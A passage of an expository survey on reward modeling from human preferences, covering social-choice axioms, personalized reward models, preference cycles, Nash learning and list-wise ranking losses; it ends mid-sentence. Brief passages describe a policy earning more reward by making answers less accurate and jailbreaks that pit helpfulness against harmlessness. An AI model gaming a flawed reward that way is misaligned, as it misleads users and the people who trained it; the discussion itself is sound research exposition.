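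*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and proposes two requirements for them from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank A above B whenever every judge does. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices on all pairs form a single ranking and some choice of weights can produce it. The scores for x, y and z break the second requirement, because they put y first, while the majority's choices form the ranking x, y, z.

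Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both properties, even when every judge's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. The same is true of the loss used in ranking support vector machines and of a wide class of other convex losses.

A constructed case with four responses shows how. Two features describe each response, its amount of detail and its accuracy. Of the judges, 70% like detail and 30% dislike it, and both groups regard accuracy as a plus. The table gives the rankings that follow if accuracy counts half as much as detail for everyone, together with the scores that fit the comparisons best:

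| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Rank for the 70% | Rank for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.36 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 4 | 2 | −0.19 |

C and D are identical except that C is more accurate. Every judge prefers C, but D scores higher because the fitted weight on accuracy is −0.21.

Disagreement about detail causes this. A has three times as much detail as B, but both beat C 70 to 30. A weighted sum that relied on detail alone would give A three times B's lead over C. To bring B's lead closer to A's, the fit has to raise B's score, and it does so by rewarding B's other distinguishing feature, its inaccuracy. The gap between C and D is tiny, but the negative weight on accuracy applies to every response. A policy trained on this reward model would earn more reward by making its responses less accurate,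 which no judge wanted.

Ignoring the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that a loss based only on which side has the majority can satisfy majority consistency, but every linear method limited to this information sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. They then construct a method that satisfies majority consistency and never overrides a unanimous preference. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The method fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the best Copeland result that some set of weights could place there.

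That method would be hard to use on ordinary reward-model data, because a typical response appears in only one comparison and so has no meaningful Copeland result. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) works with more realistic data, in which each judge has compared only some of the pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with another proof that linear rewards can violate both properties.

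It is less certain how far the results apply to a large reward model. Its last layer is a weighted sum, as Ge and colleagues note, so the theorem applies if the rest of the network is fixed. But developers usually train the whole network, which can then create a new feature for whatever the old ones fail to separate. In the example, a feature that recorded "at least some detail" would let the model give B its score without penalizing accuracy. A flexible network with plenty of data should come closer to the Borda order and share that rule's weaknesses.

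### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer who knows that judges differ can at least detect the responses on which they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide when hidden context affects how the response is judged.

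They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the instruction that applied to each pair, but the method still detected the conflict. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so the responses have a wide range of scores. Judging responses by the low end of that range made the reward model far less likely to prefer the harmful ones. The method can show that judges disagree about a response, but it can't identify which judges hold which view.

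If the data include each judge's group, the developer can train a reward model for each group. Unless each group gets its own assistant, the developer must still combine these models into one reward, but can now choose the voting rule openly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating several reward models from mixed data and training the policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In the x, y, z example, this rule would favor y over x, since x is the last choice of 40% of judges. A developer could also average the groups' rewards, weighted by group size.

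Both rules require comparing one group's scores with another's, and Bradley-Terry scores are a poor basis for that. A group whose members care little but always agree gets larger gaps between scores than a group whose members care a great deal but are divided, so it would count for more in an average. Rescaling every group's scores to the same spread removes that advantage but assumes that every group cares equally about every prompt.

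Personalized reward models go further and give each user a score of their own. A simple version uses a set of shared scoring functions $\phi_k$ and personal weights $w_{ik}$ for user $i$:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

Comparisons from all users train the shared functions, and a handful from one user are enough to estimate that user's weights. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible design in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A neural network converts some of a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with the prompt and response.

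For matters of taste, scoring answers by each user's own preferences seems clearly better than using a shared score. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, a compromise suits neither. Personalization is less attractive where a user's preference conflicts with accuracy or other people's safety. A model that learns which political views a user likes to read can learn to repeat them, and a user who prefers dangerous instructions would get a reward model that scores them highly. Ouyang and colleagues proposed models that adapt to particular groups, but noted that such models would still affect everyone else and that someone would have to decide which groups to represent.

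### The case for one written standard

A developer can answer most of these objections by arguing that judges are there to apply a policy rather than express their own preferences. A company is responsible for what its assistant does and may want it to follow a single policy, such as Anthropic's constitution. A judge who departs from that policy has made a mistake, whatever their values. On this view, judges should be interchangeable, and the remedy for disagreement is clearer rules and better training for judges.

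For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered judges' questions in a shared chat room and selected judges who tended to agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore state that the model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the judges'.

The argument is strongest for questions that a rule can settle, such as whether a response cites an invented source. A rule also makes the standard public, or at least publishable, whereas the Borda winner of forty anonymous opinions has no stated reason.

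A written standard doesn't ensure that judges apply it the same way. InstructGPT's judges were trained and instructed but still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and the unscreened held-out judges agreed with each other slightly more often. Results in search are also mixed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites one study that attributed most judging errors to failure to follow the guidelines, though that study examined only appealed judgments. The paper also cites a study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce errors. When Parry and colleagues gave judges a fixed description of what the searcher wanted, the judges still disagreed. The researchers attribute most of this disagreement to the ambiguity of the query itself.

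When a standard leaves room for judgment, judges rely on their own values. A rule to "be respectful" doesn't determine whether a joke about a religion is acceptable, so the answer in the training data depends on who judged that pair. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgments of a minority group's members when a text particularly affects that group. A written standard could include such a rule, but the developer can apply it only if members of the group judge those texts and the data record which judges belong to it.

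## The assumption that preferences are transitive

A single score can reproduce judges' choices only if those choices are consistent with each other, which a shared written standard does not guarantee. Scores rule out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes how often A must beat C, given how often A beats B and B beats C. Ordinary preferences can violate this second constraint without forming a cycle.

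### Order and strength

The rule about strength appears in the RankNet paper. Burges and colleagues show that if page $i$ beats page $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$, and $j$ beats $k$ with probability $P_{jk}$, then

$$P_{ik} = \frac{P_{ij} P_{jk}}{1 + 2 P_{ij} P_{jk} - P_{ij} - P_{jk}}$$

Two probabilities of 0.6 combine to give $0.36 / 0.52$, or 0.69. The calculation is easier with odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because odds multiply when score gaps add. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, and two such steps give odds of 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69.

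The effect compounds over longer chains. If each of ten pages beats the next with probability 0.6, the first must beat the last with probability 0.97. Burges and colleagues prove that the nine probabilities for neighboring pages determine the probabilities for all 45 pairs. The Thurstone model has the same effect, although it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. If one page beats a second with probability 0.6, and the second beats a third with probability 0.6, the first must beat the third with probability 0.69.

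A ranking without cycles requires only that A beat C with probability above 0.5. Statisticians also use an intermediate condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In the example, that means a probability of at least 0.6.

The rule about strength fails easily when two responses are nearly the same, even if nobody's preferences are circular. Suppose B is a response with a typo, A is the same response without it, and C is a different response of about equal quality. Judges prefer A to B 99% of the time and split evenly between B and C. The rule then requires A to beat C 99% of the time, but fixing a typo would hardly change how the response compares with C, so the real figure might be 51%. If all three pairs are equally common in the training data, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats C 68%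 of the time and B beats C only 33%.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, separate preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they can't. In one of their examples, the linear part has strengths of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The cyclic part has strengths of 1, 1 and −1. Treating these strengths as the logarithms of odds and adding different amounts of the cyclic part gives the following probabilities:

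| Weight on the cyclic part | A over B | B over C | A over C | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | The Bradley-Terry rule about strength |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | Strong stochastic transitivity as well |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.27 | The order itself, because the preferences form a cycle |

Preferences form a cycle only when the weight exceeds 2. They can therefore have a sizable cyclic part and still be transitive, so adding a cyclic term can improve a model's predictions even when the preferences contain no cycles.

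### How often search judges chose in a circle

Carterette and colleagues checked for cycles because they wanted to save their judges work. Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, but if preferences are transitive, a sorting algorithm can find the order from far fewer. By also assuming that a page marked "Bad" loses to every other page, they could reduce the 105 judgments to about 40.

For every three pages that a judge had compared with one another, they checked whether a judge who preferred the first to the second and the second to the third also preferred the first to the third. Transitivity held for over 99% of these triples on average, and for at least 98% with each of the six judges. Judges who flipped coins would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

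The judges had fewer opportunities to be inconsistent because they could not declare ties, they never saw a page again after marking it "Bad", and the preferred page stayed on screen. Still, the figures indicate that one person's judgments of web pages rarely form cycles.

Pooling judgments from several people is a harder test of transitivity. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, hired workers online to compare documents for 12 TREC queries. Each query had 12 documents, which make 66 pairs and 220 triples. At least three workers judged each pair. A majority vote decided the result, and ties were broken using workers' accuracy on test questions. The same worker seldom judged all three pairs in a triple, so transitivity depended on agreement between workers.

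Hui and Berberich ran the experiment once with forced choices and once with an option to call two documents equivalent:

| Judgments | Transitive triples |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96% |
| Ties allowed, all triples | 75% |
| Ties allowed, triples with no tie | 98% |
| Ties allowed, triples with one tie | 90% |
| Ties allowed, triples with two or more ties | 32% |

The last figure is less damaging than it looks, because most of these failures are not cycles. Suppose three documents have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and workers call two documents equivalent when their scores are less than 0.5 apart. They will call the first and second equivalent, and the second and third, but prefer the first to the third. Hui and Berberich count this as a failure of transitivity, although one score per document explains all three judgments.

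If workers call A and B equivalent but prefer A to C and C to B, no set of scores with a threshold for ties can fit their judgments. With ties allowed, an average query had about 55 failures of transitivity among its 220 triples. About 44 of these were in triples with two or more ties, where scores and a threshold can account for each failure. The other 11 are 5% of all triples, close to the 4% failure rate under forced choice. Allowing ties seems to have changed what the workers could express much more than how consistent they were.

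The documents were also fairly easy to tell apart. Hui and Berberich chose four documents from each of three official relevance grades, so 208 of the 220 triples contained documents with different grades. A cycle in one of those triples requires at least one majority vote against the official grades, and they excluded workers who contradicted those grades too often on test questions. Assistant responses to the same prompt are often much closer in quality.

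### Data formats that cannot contain a cycle

Many datasets can't provide evidence about cyclic preferences. RankNet's search pairs were derived from grades, so they could not contain a cycle, even if a judge shown the pages two at a time would have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The rankings used to train InstructGPT also cannot record a judge's circular preferences. A judge who ranks four responses without ties can produce 24 different orders, while a judge who compares each of the six pairs separately can produce 64 patterns of choices. The other 40 patterns all contain a cycle, so a judge with circular preferences has to go against at least one of them to complete the ranking. Two judges could rank the same responses in contradictory orders, but most of InstructGPT's tasks had only one judge.

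Cycles are even harder to detect in ordinary reward-model data, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. Detecting a cycle takes three comparisons among the same three responses. A developer can find no cycles in a million training pairs simply because no two pairs share a response.

Those extra comparisons would also help to check individual judges. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes measuring a judge's consistency by looking for cycles instead of asking the same question twice. This assumes that the judge applies fixed criteria. If a judge compares A and B on accuracy, B and C on tone, and C and A on safety, the preferences may form a cycle even though the judge made no mistakes. General instructions to pick the "better" response allow judges to change criteria in this way.

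### How three consistent judges produce a cycle

Cycles can also appear when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. Response A is brief, B is detailed, and C is cautious and recommends seeing a doctor. Three judges rank them as follows:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three judges compare A, B and C. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each pair has a two-to-one majority, and together the majorities form a cycle. This is known as the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who analyzed it in 1785. Training the judges better wouldn't remove the cycle, since no judge has contradicted themselves.

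As with Burges's confused judge, training equally on these three pairs gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is 67 to 33. The scores correctly show that no response wins more often than the others overall, but they don't show which response beats which.

A preference model that recorded the cycle wouldn't settle which single response developers should choose for the burn question either. Whichever one they chose, two of the three judges would prefer another one.

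### When a reward model can match the majority

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for when scores can match majority preferences. Scores match if each response scores higher, by any margin, than every response it beats by majority. When no majority vote is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

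Scores can match the majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles. In a cycle, each response beats the next and the last beats the first, so the scores would have to fall at every step and still end higher than they started. If there are no cycles, the majorities put the responses in a single order, and scoring each response by the number of others it beats reproduces that order.

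Checking for cycles only requires checking sets of three items, because any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles.

Liu and colleagues then estimate how likely cycles are. With three responses, they drew random shares of the population for each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. With many responses, they let each judge draw a ranking from the Luce model. Every response has a positive weight $\lambda$. The judge picks a favorite with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, picks the next from those left, and continues until all the responses have a place. The chance of the ranking $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$ is

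$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_n} \times \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n} \times \cdots \times \frac{\lambda_{n-1}}{\lambda_{n-1} + \lambda_n}$$

For a fixed panel of at least three judges and weights that stay within fixed limits, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the number of judges and the limits on the weights. The chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

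If three judges rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. If they instead rank 300 responses at random, and these are divided into 100 separate triples, the chance that none of the triples forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. The chance of avoiding a cycle among all 300 responses is even lower, because they contain millions of other triples.

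### Whether real responses fit that model

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences accurately. Their theorem supports something narrower. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn judge ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with $\log \lambda$ as the score. If the developer could ask the whole population, the reward model would be exactly right and no cycles would occur, except where equal weights produce a tied vote. The cycles in the theorem come from using a small panel to rank an ever-growing number of responses.

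A larger panel of judges removes most cycles in the majority preference when the responses clearly differ. If three responses have preference weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle is 2.5% with three judges and below 0.1% with 101. If the weights are equal, a larger panel doesn't help, and the chance of a cycle approaches about 9%. But each majority also gets closer to 50% as the panel grows, so a reward model that puts two of these responses in the wrong order does little harm.

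The limits on the weights also matter because they guarantee an unlimited number of responses that could plausibly beat one another. A language model can produce that many because it can express the same answer in countless ways, and three judges' choices among paraphrases could easily form a cycle. One such cycle is enough to satisfy the theorem, even if the reward model is right about every difference that users would notice.

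Cycles that persist in a large population require something the Luce model leaves out, such as groups of people with different but stable rankings. The burn example would produce a cycle among a million judges if a third of them held each of the three rankings. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cyclic preferences in real data, but that study did not cover assistant responses. Researchers have mostly used model judges to study how often cycles occur in preferences between assistant responses.

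### Cycle rates for model judges

Jahan and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on answers to open-ended questions. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of the triples tested, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Hui and Berberich's 4%, because Jahan and colleagues excluded triples in which the first two comparisons had already ruled out a cycle. For example, if the model ranked B above both A and C, no result between A and C could complete a cycle. In the remaining triples, random choices would produce a cycle half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for all triples.

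If the answers came in random order, it is possible to estimate the rate for all triples. Let $c$ be the share of all triples that form a cycle. The excluded triples are all transitive, and B is in the middle in a third of the transitive ones. The reported rate $r$ is then

$$r = \frac{c}{c + (1 - c)/3}$$

Solving for $c$ gives these estimates:

| Model judge | Reported cycle rate | Estimated rate for all triples |
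|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | 5.7% |

On this scale, the two less consistent models are near the pooled crowd workers in search, while GPT-4o is closer to Carterette's individual judges. The comparison is rough because the materials were different.

Some of the cycles may have come from the order in which the answers appeared, because a judge that tends to pick the first answer can create a cycle among answers it would otherwise rank consistently. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers in each pair, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for both Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4, the two models with the most cycles, but hardly changed for GPT-4o.

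*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also counts failures of transitivity by model judges, using the public datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It counts a failure whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. If a judge may declare ties, a tie between A and C also counts, so a failure is not necessarily a cycle, as with Hui and Berberich's results.

Neither of these counts measures how often human judges have cyclic preferences among assistant responses. Jahan and colleagues had 1.3 million human preferences but ran the cycle test only on models. The human votes came from many people, so a cycle could have reflected either disagreement between voters or inconsistency within one voter's choices.

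### Several rankings inside one judge

A model judge may produce cycles for the same reason that a group of people does. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. Combining answers from different rankings can produce a cycle, as it did with the three judges of the burn responses.

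Seven open-weight models did four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and with the items in both orders.

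Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity and measured how far each triple fell short of it. In nearly every case, they rejected the explanation that the shortfall came from a single ranking plus random noise. The result held when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so position bias could not explain it. Some of the failures were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

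Rejecting strong stochastic transitivity doesn't show that cycles are common, though. The preferences in the example of the corrected typo also violate it, yet they have a consistent order. The test assumes that the noise in judging one item is unrelated to the noise in judging another. This is wrong for near-duplicates, because whatever makes a judge undervalue one usually affects the other. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish such shared noise from multiple rankings.

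Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. With $\pi_k$ as the share of answers that follow ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ as the share of those that are random, the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\, \sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) \right]$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$. They hid one-fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden pairs as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

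Several rankings can result from repeated errors rather than several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. City populations are a matter of fact, so at least one of these positions is a mistake that the model makes repeatedly. For a factual prompt, a developer would want to correct the error, but keeping a separate reward model for each ranking would preserve it.

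Chawla and colleagues also applied the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine. The largest ranking, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them. The model Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the largest human one and bore no relation to the third, which had 15%. This is direct evidence that pooled human preferences can contain opposing rankings. It doesn't show how often pooled preferences form cycles, and people probably disagree less about most requests to an assistant than about whom a car should hit.

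### Training a policy against an opponent

Developers who expect cycles can model preferences between pairs of responses directly instead of giving each response its own score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The probabilities for different pairs need not agree with a single ranking.

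Without scores, the policy needs a new goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy $\pi^*$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. For the burn question, the equilibrium policy likewise gives each response a third of the time, and no other policy can win more than half of its comparisons against it.

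Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to show how the result differs from RLHF's. One group always prefers B to A, another always prefers A to C, and a third always prefers C to B. Each group chooses randomly between the other pairs. Small changes in group size have these effects:

| Group sizes | Response with the highest Bradley-Terry score | Equilibrium shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | A | 35%, 35%, 30% |
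| 36%, 32%, 32% | B | 32%, 32%, 36% |

A policy trained only to maximize the score would switch from always giving A to always giving B, while the equilibrium shifts by a few percentage points. In practice, the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, makes the switch less abrupt. In the first row, A's score is only about 0.07 higher than B's, so training with $\beta = 1$ raises the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 7%. With $\beta = 0.01$, training multiplies that ratio by nearly 800.

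During training, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response is better. Munos and colleagues tried two kinds of opponent, one that mixes the current policy with the original language model and one that follows a running average of past policies. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. They constructed the cycle among the three groups as an example and did not find it in the summaries.

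The method takes more computation than RLHF because each reward requires two responses and a preference model that reads both. Ranking many candidates takes even more, because 100 responses make 4,950 pairs. RankNet's designers scored pages one at a time to avoid this problem. The model's preference can also depend on which response comes first. Developers can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by shuffling the order in the training data.

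Varied responses aren't guaranteed either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response if a majority prefers it to each of the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth wins 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons with them. The policy always gives the fourth, and never the responses that large minorities preferred to it. A cycle among the other responses doesn't affect the outcome. A single score could also rank the fourth response first, although Bradley-Terry training doesn't always rank such a response first, as the Borda example with x, y and z showed.

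### Representing cycles without comparing every pair

The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids the cost of reading every pair. A language model reads each response once and produces a short list of numbers, or vector, in place of a single score. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the logarithm of the odds that it beats response $j$ is

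$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s_{ij}$, so the result can't depend on which comes first. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the vectors have length 1, it becomes the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three such vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees produce a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 0.70. The model can also multiply $s_{ij}$ by a factor that depends on the prompt, which makes the preferences stronger or weaker.

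Longer vectors can represent more complicated patterns, and with enough numbers per response they can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Most of the computation still goes into running the model once per response, so 100 responses need 100 runs. Comparing all 4,950 pairs afterward takes only simple arithmetic.

To test whether the general preference model could learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated on several criteria. They switched criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness, so that the preferences formed a circle. The general preference model correctly predicted the preference in 100% of the test pairs in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did so in between 50.0% and 62.9%.

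No model that gives each response a single score could have done much better, because any ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, which limits accuracy to 67%. The experiment therefore confirms what each formula can represent. It can't show how often real judges have cyclic preferences, because the researchers built the cycles into the data.

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. With the extra numbers, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a small base model, Gemma-2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. These gains can't come from predicting cycles correctly, because RewardBench tests each pair separately. The extra numbers may make the model more flexible.

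The results for trained policies are less favorable. Zhang and colleagues trained policies for three rounds with two algorithms, SPPO and their own GPO, in which the policy improves by competing with its own earlier responses. GPT-4-turbo then compared the results with its own responses in AlpacaEval 2.0. Model judges often favor long responses, so the test also reports a win rate adjusted for length:

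| Base model and algorithm | Win rate: Bradley-Terry | Win rate: general preference model | Adjusted for length: Bradley-Terry | Adjusted for length: general preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

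The table lists the base models of the preference models, while the policy always started from Llama-3-8B. By the third round, the general preference model had a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in every row, but a lower adjusted win rate. At least part of its apparent advantage came from length, since the policies trained with it averaged between 2,385 and 3,249 tokens per response, compared with 1,948 to 2,151 for those trained with Bradley-Terry.

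### Putting the score back

A vector model can fail to represent one response that beats all the others, which a single score represents easily. In the two-number version, each response is an arrow, and it beats those whose arrows lie within the half-circle ahead of its own. Three arrows that form a cycle never fit into one half-circle, so no fourth arrow can beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors help, but that for any fixed length there are cycles in which no single response can beat every member.

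Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for response $i$, and $W$ is a fixed matrix used to compare two vectors in the same way as the formula for $a$ and $b$. If a response is much better than the rest, a high $r$ ranks it above all of them, and the vectors can still represent a cycle among the others. The model processes each response once, so the computation also grows linearly with the number of responses.

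The test for cycles was again synthetic. Huang and colleagues arranged three UltraFeedback responses in a cycle and added a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as models learned to recognize the winner, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The new model learned to recognize the winner faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response and ended with higher accuracy. A general preference model with two numbers per response never learned the cycle.

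The gains on real preferences were small. In most RewardBench 2 categories, a model must pick the best of four responses. With Gemma-2B, the new model scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new model scored 71.0% and Bradley-Terry 70.1%. The general preference model, which uses vectors without a separate score, scored just under Bradley-Terry.

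These gains also do not measure how cyclic human preferences are, because the two parts of the formula separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. When Huang and colleagues checked a trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and they concede that the vectors may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

The method for training policies gives the score more weight than the cyclic part. In training round $t$, it multiplies the score part by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic part has no influence in the first round, and by the third its weight is 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the score. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, this schedule reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points above the same model with equal weights throughout.

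## The assumption that pairs are independent

Even preference models that can represent cycles train on a sum of losses, one per pair, which treats each pair as independent evidence. Pairs that come from the same page, ranking or judge aren't independent. Scoring also assumes that a preference between two items is independent of what else is on offer. Search engineers ran into both problems before anyone trained a reward model.

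### Pairs that share a page

RankNet's 3,464,289 training pairs came from 384,314 feature vectors, so the average vector appeared in about 18 pairs. One wrong rating could affect all of a page's pairs, and the loss would count each as an independent observation.

Treating dependent pairs as independent doesn't by itself bias the scores. The scores that minimize the loss depend on how often each item beats each other item, not on which results came from the same rating. It does affect how much the data can support. Liu (2009), a survey of learning to rank, notes that pairs of documents violate the basic assumption of classification that examples are independent, so estimating how well a pairwise ranker will do on new queries requires a different theory.

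Pair counts also affect how much weight each query gets. Burges and colleagues give the number of pairs for a query with $n_j$ pages at rating level $j$ as

$$\sum_{j=2}^{L} n_j \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} n_i$$

where $L$ is the number of levels. Suppose two queries have 100 pages each. One has a single relevant page, which gives 99 pairs, and the other has 50 relevant pages, which gives 2,500. The second query then has 25 times as many terms in the loss, although users may care equally about both. Liu reports that pair counts in data from a commercial search engine were very uneven even across queries with similar numbers of documents.

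The simplest remedy is to divide each query's loss by its number of pairs. A 2006 version of the ranking support vector machine, called IR-SVM, did this. With $m_i$ as the number of pairs for query $i$, it minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{n \in \text{query } i} \xi_n$$

where $\xi_n$ is again the amount by which pair $n$ falls short of the required lead. According to Liu, this change significantly improved rankings. Since IR-SVM still trains on pairs, the improvement shows that the uneven weights had been doing real damage.

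### A loss for the whole list

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) went further in *Learning to Rank* and stopped using pairs. They argued that assuming document pairs are drawn independently from one distribution is too strong, and that training on pairs favors queries with many of them. They also noted that minimizing errors on pairs isn't the same as minimizing errors in the ranking. Their method, ListNet, compares the whole list of scores for a query with the whole list of judgments.

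ListNet turns each list into a set of probabilities. If the ranker gives page $j$ the score $s_j$, the probability that page $j$ belongs at the top is

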